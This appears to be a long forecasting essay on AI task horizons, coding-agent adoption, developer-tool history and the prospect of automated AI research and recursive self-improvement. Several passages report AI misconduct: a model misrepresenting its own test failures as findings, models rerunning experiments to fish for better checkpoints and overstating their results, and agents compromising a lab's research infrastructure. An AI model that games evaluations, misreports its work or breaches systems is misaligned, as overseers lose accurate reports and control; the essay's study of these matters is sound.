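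In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That month, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

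In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. If a work week means 40 hours, the January forecast was too low, and the March forecast looks too high with a few weeks of the year left.

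The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

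Increasing task length by the same factor also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Long tasks and real jobs

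A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a programmer's job for a week. METR explains that its main tasks are self-contained and precisely described, with results that a computer can check. AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The horizon is also based on how long the tasks take people who are new to them, and an employee who knows the code may need much less time.

The November update added tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where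 AI companies can easily check answers and train models on the results.

Coding is therefore likely to be automated sooner than the rest of a developer's job, such as deciding what to build. Amdahl's law would then still apply, and less and less of the remaining work would be suited to AI.

Companies' own records imply much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark estimates with the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so the lag was increasing. These figures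 may understate the models' improvement, because staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that none of their work was usable without changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

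In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's work in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

An average score of 65% is weak evidence of how soon automation will come. A person still has to find and fix what is wrong with a result that meets 90% of the criteria, and may only become unnecessary when a result meets them all. Scores can therefore rise for a long time with little labour saved, until a lot is saved at once. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks also makes progress look slower. The October test had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If they counted equally, a twelfth task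 with a perfect score would have raised the leaders' average from 65% to 68%.

### Agents in large numbers

Coding agents can add to the supply of labour, which none of the earlier developer tools could do. A compiler makes programmers faster but can't replace them, while a coding agent can take a task that a firm would otherwise have hired somebody to do. The firm can also start a hundred copies of the agent in the morning and stop them at night. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing capacity available to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

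A hundred copies of an agent help only if they can divide the work. Cotra argues that long projects are usually easier to split than short ones. Several people can hardly share a one-hour bug fix, because each step depends on the last. But in a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can write the checkout page while another writes the code that tracks stock. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might manage others on projects of any size.

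Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents cost little to run and don't tire, so they can write far more plans and progress notes than people would. Given very precise instructions, they have already built a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, that would each have taken a person weeks or months.

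Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time supervising AI. On that view, human attention remains scarce however many agents a firm can afford. A hundred agents may submit a hundred times as many changes, but the people who approve those changes work no faster. Agents could review each other's changes, but copies of the same model may overlook the same faults. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that AI is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that most jobs include many other kinds of task.

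Whether AI coding tools belong in this reference class depends on how much software firms will let agents release without human approval. Firms that read every change will probably see gains like those from earlier tools. Letting agents release software unread could bring far larger gains, but firms would also have to deal with the agents' mistakes. Firms can drop approval for internal tools before payment systems, for example, so earlier tools may stop being a good reference class for some parts of the job before others.

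### Falling prices

AI is also getting cheaper unusually fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. By their comparison, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the price of computing power.

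When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Estimates also vary widely by method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

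Low prices should help new uses of AI spread, as they helped programming environments in the 1980s. But they raise output much less once people's time is the main cost. Suppose a change to a program costs $10 in AI use and $90 in the time of the people who specify, check and release it. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total from $100 to about $91. Another 13-fold fall saves only about 70 cents more. Falling prices are therefore a reason to expect a large effect on output only if AI also takes over some of the work that accounts for the $90.

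### The reference class problem

AI coding tools are editor add-ons, products that improve after purchase, and substitutes for some labour. Each description puts them in a different class with a different base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem. For example, a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with smokers, runners and other 50-year-olds, and the laws of probability don't determine which group's death rate applies.

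VS Code was a better guide than Git to how far AI tools would spread in five years, but a forecaster who uses only the closest match can't tell how wide the range around the forecast should be.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticised loose appeals to the outside view. People had stretched the term to cover many different habits, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't show that all these habits do. Kokotajlo advised people to name the method they were using instead of the term. He also warned that people sometimes present an analogy as a reference class, which should contain more cases and match the new case more closely.

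A forecaster who treats AI as just another developer tool has only three earlier tools with usable adoption figures for five years after release. The forecast therefore rests largely on analogy, and the forecaster should say which features matter. Adoption depends most on whether individuals can start using the tool alone, while output depends more on who checks the work and how much of the job the tool can do.

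The record can still be useful if forecasters test it. Git's average growth rate, for example, was a good guide to the spread of AI tools after 2023. Kokotajlo would call this trend extrapolation. METR's doubling time is also an extrapolated trend, so a forecaster who uses METR's chart instead of the history of tools still has to assume that the future will resemble some part of the past.

### Electricity, smartphones, factories and cash machines

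Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compares computers with electric power. Central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s.

At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. The change was slow because owners had little reason to scrap old buildings that still made money.

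Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as evidence that large effects take decades, but the same history can support someone who expects a large effect from AI, because a study of factories in 1900 would have missed most of electricity's benefit. Software teams can also change how they review and release code without constructing new buildings, so the delay will probably be shorter than forty years. Electricity is a better guide than Git to how an effect can grow after adoption, though it is less useful for estimating how long that growth takes.

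Jonathan Mann's *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023, used three other comparisons to forecast how many Americans would have computer and mathematical jobs in 2025.

| Comparison | What happened | Main weakness as a guide to AI coding |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Almost nobody had one in 2005, but most Americans did by 2015 | It concerns how fast a product spreads, not its effect on jobs |
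| Factory automation and outsourcing | Jobs began falling in 1989, and losses sped up in the late 1990s | Trade policy and recessions also affected jobs |
| Cash machines | They were in wide use from the late 1970s, but bank teller jobs peaked in 2007 | Online banking may explain much of the later fall |

The history of factory automation and cash machines suggests that employment can hold steady for a decade or more before it falls. A forecaster with data on bank tellers only up to 2000 would have concluded that automation had not harmed them.

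### A forecast for 2025

Mann expected computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 5.5% between 2023 and 2025. Mann started from 4% growth without AI, added 3.5% for new kinds of AI business and 1% for projects that cheaper programming would make worthwhile, and subtracted 3% for workers AI would replace.

The total number of jobs is a weak test of this reasoning, because AI accounts for only 1.5 of the 5.5 points. A change in interest rates could easily move the total by more. The assumptions behind the forecast are easier to check:

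- **Adoption.** Mann expected 55% of developers to use language models for most of their programming by 2025, with a range of 35% to 75%. The closest measure in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey is daily use of AI tools, which at 47% falls within the range.
- **Productivity.** The forecast assumed a gain of 25%, because developers coded 55% faster and spent 45% of their time coding. If "55% faster" means 55% less time, as in the Copilot experiment, the saving is a quarter of the working week and output should rise by a third. But other studies found that developers spend far less of their time coding, and 25% was near the top of the results from workplace trials of Copilot.
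- **New jobs.** This was the largest effect of AI in the forecast and had the least support. Mann assumed that AI businesses would eventually supply 10% of technology jobs, as machine learning had, and that 35% of those jobs would exist by 2025.

The forecast also treated all workers alike. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to track American employment by age. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. AI may have caused part of the fall, but interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended at around the same time.

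The positive effect of AI in Mann's forecast depended on timing. Job losses required developers to adopt the tools and firms to reorganise, so only about 19% of them would happen by 2025. New AI businesses required only the reorganisation. In the long run, the same assumptions add 10% and 5% to jobs and remove 15%, so AI's overall effect is about zero.

### Whether better tools raise demand for programmers

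A tool that makes programmers more productive can lead a firm to hire more of them or fewer. Mann describes an online shop with three programmers, each paid $100,000 a year. A product recommendation system would bring in $150,000 a year but need two more programmers, so the shop would lose $50,000 a year. If a tool makes each programmer 25% more productive, four can do the work of five, so the shop needs to hire only one and gains $50,000 a year. Another firm has three programmers but only enough work for two and a half. With the same tool, two can do all the work, and the firm can dismiss the third.

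The balance depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. If firms pass on the whole saving in lower prices, a simple formula gives the change in jobs:

Jobs after / jobs before = G^(ε − 1)

G is a programmer's output with the tool divided by their output without it. The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The jobs forecast depends more on ε when G is larger. If G is 1.25, jobs fall by 15% when ε is 0.25, stay the same when it is 1, and rise by 25% when it is 2. If G is 5, jobs fall by 70% when ε is 0.25, stay the same when it is 1, and rise to five times their original number when it is 2.

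Mann used an elasticity of 0.25, from studies with estimates between 0.15 and 0.7. Those studies measured how hiring responds to wages, which may differ greatly from how software purchases respond to price. Early FORTRAN users wrote programs they would not have attempted in machine code, so cheaper programming created some new demand.

US technology jobs grew by about 2.6% a year between 1999 and 2021, about 76% in total, while tools such as distributed version control, CI, the cloud and containers were spreading. But the internet and smartphones also created much of the work for programmers in those years. We cannot observe how many programmers firms would have hired with the tools of 1999, so the growth shows only that employment can grow while tools improve.

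The history of earlier developer tools is a weaker guide to agents. When compilers made software cheaper and people bought more of it, firms still needed programmers to write the extra software. If agents can write and check it, demand for software could rise several-fold without creating many jobs. Programmers would keep their jobs longest where firms still needed a person to decide what to build or to approve the result.

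### Giving weights to two classes

A forecaster who can't choose between two reference classes can give each a weight. For example, the forecaster might want to predict how much finished work a software firm will deliver per person in five years. The numbers here are assumptions. Output per person would be 1.25 times today's level if AI behaves like earlier developer tools, and 5 times if it behaves like a technology that takes over most of a job. The second figure is roughly what Amdahl's law gives when AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast.

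One forecaster gives the developer tools a weight of 80% and the job-replacing technologies 20%. The mean forecast is:

0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.0

Another forecaster gives each class 50%, for a mean of 3.1.

| Weights | Mean output | Median output | Output implied by mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 2.0 times | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% / 50% | 3.1 times | Anything from 1.25 to 5 times | 2.0 times |

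The median is misleading because it doesn't reflect the less likely class. At 80/20 it is 1.25, the same as if the forecaster were certain that AI resembled earlier tools. It is also unstable when the weights are nearly equal, since moving from 51/49 to 49/51 raises the median from 1.25 to 5 but the mean by less than 0.1.

The mean takes account of both classes but describes an outcome that neither predicts. It also depends on whether the forecaster averages output or time. At 80/20, mean output is 2.0 times today's, but the mean time for a fixed piece of work is 68% of today's, which corresponds to only 1.5 times the output. Mean output suits forecasting how much software the firm will deliver, and mean time suits forecasting how soon it will finish a particular job.

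Some decisions need the full forecast, not just its mean. Suppose the firm now releases 100 changes a month and must decide how many to be able to review in five years. It will need to review 125 if AI resembles earlier tools and 500 if AI takes over most of the job. Each unused review slot costs $1, and each change left waiting costs several dollars. If the firm gives the first case 80% weight and the second 20%, it should plan for 125 if a waiting change costs less than $4, and for 500 if it costs more. Planning for the mean of 200 is never the cheapest choice. With equal weights, the $4 threshold falls to $1.

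New evidence should change the weights. Suppose completed tasks at adopting firms rise by less than 12% in the first year, as Chen and Stratton found. The forecasters agree that such a small rise had a 90% chance if AI resembles earlier tools and a 45% chance if it will eventually take over most of the job. The evidence is then twice as likely under the first view, so the odds in favour of that view double, moving the weights from 80/20 to about 89/11 and from 50/50 to about 67/33. The two means fall to 1.7 and 2.5. The forecasters are closer together but still disagree, because both thought a slow first year was fairly likely.

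## Forecasting the automation of AI research from the tool record

AI companies use coding agents to build the next generation of AI, so a gain in software output could lead to better agents. Forecasts often treat three claims as one: AI writes research code, AI speeds up research, and the speedup compounds. Each can be true while the next is false. A laboratory could write eight times as much code without getting research results any sooner, or double its research speed and then stay at that speed. The first claim is well supported, researchers dispute the evidence for the second, and the third rests mostly on theoretical models.

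The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the endpoint of this process, where AI develops its successors with no human intervention. Earlier developer tools helped to build their successors, but they never came close to doing so without human intervention.

### Tools that build tools

Linus Torvalds was keeping Git's own code in Git four days after he started writing it. Compiler writers similarly use a compiler to translate its own source code. GCC's developers build a new version in three steps. An older compiler translates the new source code, the resulting compiler translates the same code again, and the second resulting compiler translates it once more. The second may run faster than the first because a better compiler produced it. The third should bring no further gain, because the faster compiler still translates code by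 the same rules. It should be identical to the second, and the developers check that it is.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the history of tools to question whether a small group could quickly become dominant by improving itself. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another repeatedly until it can more or less take over the world. Hanson pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that would help the people building them. His team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it showed about 1,000 computer professionals a system with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood mutual improvement early, had a skilled team and pursued the plan for years, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else.

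Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought an AI might improve itself very rapidly, replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", an essay from the debate that he, Hanson and colleagues later published as a book. He argued that the mouse made people more productive, but hardly more productive at inventing the next productivity gain. Engelbart's tools improved while the brains that designed them stayed the same. An AI that could improve the system doing the designing would be different.

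One reader of the exchange pointed out that computers have long helped to design computers, and that nobody could lay out billions of transistors without the previous generation of machines. Yet chips improved at a fairly steady pace for decades, perhaps because each improvement was harder than the last. Another reader noted that Engelbart's team expected users to learn a one-handed keyboard, which hardly anyone else wanted to do. If that is why the plan stalled, the case is better evidence about adoption than about self-improvement.

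Engelbart's work is a single case, and Hanson chose it knowing the outcome. It is a good reason not to treat a tool's use in its own development as a sign of runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because they can do some of the design work themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

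### One gain or a chain of gains

Suppose AI progress consists of ten stages, each of which would take a year with today's tools. A tool that makes researchers 1.25 times as fast cuts the total from ten years to eight. The speedup is permanent but doesn't grow, so the tenth stage takes as long as the first.

In a loop, finishing each stage makes researchers 1.25 times as fast at the next. The first stage takes a year, the second takes 0.8 years and the tenth takes about seven weeks. All ten take four and a half years. If each stage is also harder than the one before, the loop may not speed anything up:

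| Extra work in each new stage | Time for ten stages | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years | Speeds up |
| 15% | 7.1 years | Speeds up slowly |
| 25% | 10 years | Stays level |
| 35% | 14.5 years | Slows down |

At 25%, the feedback loop is working at full strength, yet progress looks exactly as it would with no new tools and no rise in difficulty. A steady record therefore can't show that past tools produced no feedback, or rule out that stronger feedback would outpace the rise in difficulty.

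### The condition for acceleration

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has turned this comparison into a formal condition. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden consider a case where AI already does all AI research and the stock of chips is fixed. Better software then has a similar effect to a larger research staff, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.

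The condition depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. In a simplified version of the model, S is the level of software and R is all the research effort so far:

S = R^r

AI researchers add to R at a rate proportional to S, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 11% less time when r is 1.2 and 35% more when r is 0.7.

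Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both accelerating and slowing progress. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The condition also applies only after full automation. While people still do part of the research, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from better software.

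Forecasters need a unit for "progress" to use any such model. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses effective compute, which is how many times more computing power an older model's developers would have needed to match a newer model using the algorithms of their own time. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and its research halves the amount needed for a given result, its effective compute rises fourfold. One of those two doublings comes from research and the other from buying more chips, so a forecaster who attributed both to research would overstate its progress.

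### The limit set by computing power

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A common assumption is that research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Ten times the labour with the same chips then gives about 3.2 (√10) times the speed. The gain is smaller if no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. The formula that Demirer and colleagues used for stages of software production can also represent this case, with labour growing and computing power fixed. The table gives labour and computing power equal weight.

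| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the square-root rule) | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |

There is little good evidence about which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from leading AI companies' spending. One version gave about 2.6, which makes labour and chips good substitutes, but the estimate fell to about zero when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, likewise found that disagreements over how far automation could go depended on assumptions.

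Scarce chips also make acceleration harder to sustain. Under the square-root rule, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only 1.41, so r would have to exceed 2 for acceleration to continue. Better software partly relaxes this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs, though researchers may respond by running bigger experiments. Some estimates of r already account for scarce chips, so adjusting them again would count the scarcity twice.

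OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, research labour would have been 4.1 times as large as with humans alone, and the square-root rule would give twice the speed. If agent work were worth a third as much, the speed would be about 1.4 times as high.

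The same report suggests that chips were scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers quickly offset about 85% of that decline with other projects, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than they had chips to run.

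### What agents finish alone

OpenAI has also estimated how often agents complete research tasks without help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

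If both trends followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, agents would reach 90% on either length of task in early 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so its goal is at least consistent with its own figures. But each curve is based on two data points, and researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the tasks may have become harder as agents improved. With a ceiling below 100%, agents would reach 90% later or never.

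Even 90% would leave out much of the job. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. Over the previous six months, people also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The gains in code are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this to estimate how much faster research had become. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, as labour and chips do under the square-root rule, then an eightfold rise in code implies that research output rose by √8, or 2.8 times. Kwa also considered the opposite extreme, where every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. With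 the same half-time split, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of each. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

That exception matters. One reader of Kwa's note replied that a team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Similarly, AI increased releases on GitHub far less than it increased lines of code. Kwa described the estimate as a personal view and said that others at METR disagree with it.

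In a survey, Anthropic's employees also estimated their own productivity gain from AI at around fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the survey and asks Anthropic to publish what it asked and how long people spent answering. Such caution is justified, because developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

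### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project, which involves more than finishing its individual tasks. Owen and Bye chose a recent human-invented training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

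Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when compared over similar training times, because its method slowed training considerably. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also overstated the novelty and effectiveness of their methods in their write-ups.

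GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also failed to match its result. So a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle, because these models struggled to carry out an existing idea.

This was one technique, and a researcher given the same budget might also have failed to invent something as good. The inflated results matter more for a forecast of research speed, because people would have to check every claim an agent makes.

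Kirgis and colleagues found a similar divide in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Agents do better when a single number defines success. By April 2026, the record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible included four contributions credited to agents.

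### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of faster improvement. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

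METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based this on an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4.

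Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. That is far above the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

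Like the early studies of CI, the estimate of AI's share is weak because it compares before with after and has no control group. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because of a training method that had helped OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to explain that speedup.

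METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but that doesn't answer an objection about training methods. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, when the trend changed. A second doubling at OpenAI would be better evidence for AI assistance, because its reasoning models could not explain both doublings.

OpenAI's data do contain a sharp break, but in a different measure, pretraining loss. This loss reflects how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

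In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary human work could explain this. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up this phase of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within months. Two years of progress at the old rate would have lowered loss by only 0.044, while nine months at the new rate lowered it by about 0.12. But the old rate includes the stalled years, so it probably understates how much the delayed work contributed, and the comparison can't settle whether human work was enough.

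Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's data has the reverse problem, a break in loss that doesn't appear in two broad indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. Until someone tests that, forecasters should not treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in research speed.

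### The AI 2027 coder forecast

The best-known forecast of automated research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Its turning point is the arrival of an AI system called the superhuman coder. A company with this system could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each doing the coding part of research 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The scenario's fictional company reaches this point in March 2027. It then has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30-fold, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast because research also depends on things other than coding.

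Two calculations accompanied the scenario. One extended METR's task-length trend to the length of task that a superhuman coder would need to handle. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tests, then added time for what the tests left out, such as working in large codebases or without quick feedback. Both shortened the remaining time to account for AI helping with its own development.

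In December 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues replaced these calculations with a model that has separate terms for coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste (the ability to choose which experiments to run). The model also adds a milestone, the automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. Their revised forecast put full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because they assumed AI would help less before that point. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates more than a year earlier.

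Tool history is most relevant to estimating that interim help. If four years of work remain at the pace of research without AI, an average speedup of 1.3 would shorten the wait to 3.1 years, and a speedup of 2 would shorten it to two years. Studies of ordinary firms support low values, since early adopters of agents completed at most 12% more tasks. METR's work at Anthropic supports a value nearer 1.7. A forecasting model could use a range that covers both, weighted towards the Anthropic figure because the forecast is about AI laboratories.

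The record can also help forecasters judge how test results carry over to real work. Naam found that models manage much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each fourfold error in the required task length moves the forecast by about seven months. The history of CASE tools suggests adding a delay between when a system could replace a coding staff and when it does. This history doesn't help much in predicting when the capability will arrive, which depends on trends in AI.

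Those trends currently favour earlier dates. Mowshowitz interprets METR's findings to mean that AI research is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He also cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anyone extending such a curve to 100% has to assume a ceiling, as with Git in 2014, though here they are more likely to set it too high, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that agents do worst, such as deciding what to study.

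### Laboratories that build their own tools

Staff at an AI laboratory can use a model before its release, so their lead time, counted from release, can be negative. They don't need to buy licences, and the people who build the agent can fix the problems their colleagues have with it. IBM's FORTRAN customers had some of these advantages, but they depended on IBM for the compiler.

Coding-agent use inside OpenAI has grown faster than use of any earlier tool. The median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Usage therefore quadrupled in about two months, which agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports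 that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

Growth like this can't last, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to almost $10 million a day per researcher. The figures also use OpenAI's customer prices, which may be well above its own computing costs. More importantly, they measure depth of use, not output. A researcher who runs ten agents overnight and keeps one result has used ten times as much AI as one who runs a single agent and keeps its result.

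Agents may also shorten the learning period that slowed cloud adoption. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents for help instead, and one team ended its sessions.

Other delays remain, and powerful agents have created new ones that firms adopting Git never faced. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August, it confined Astra to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities.

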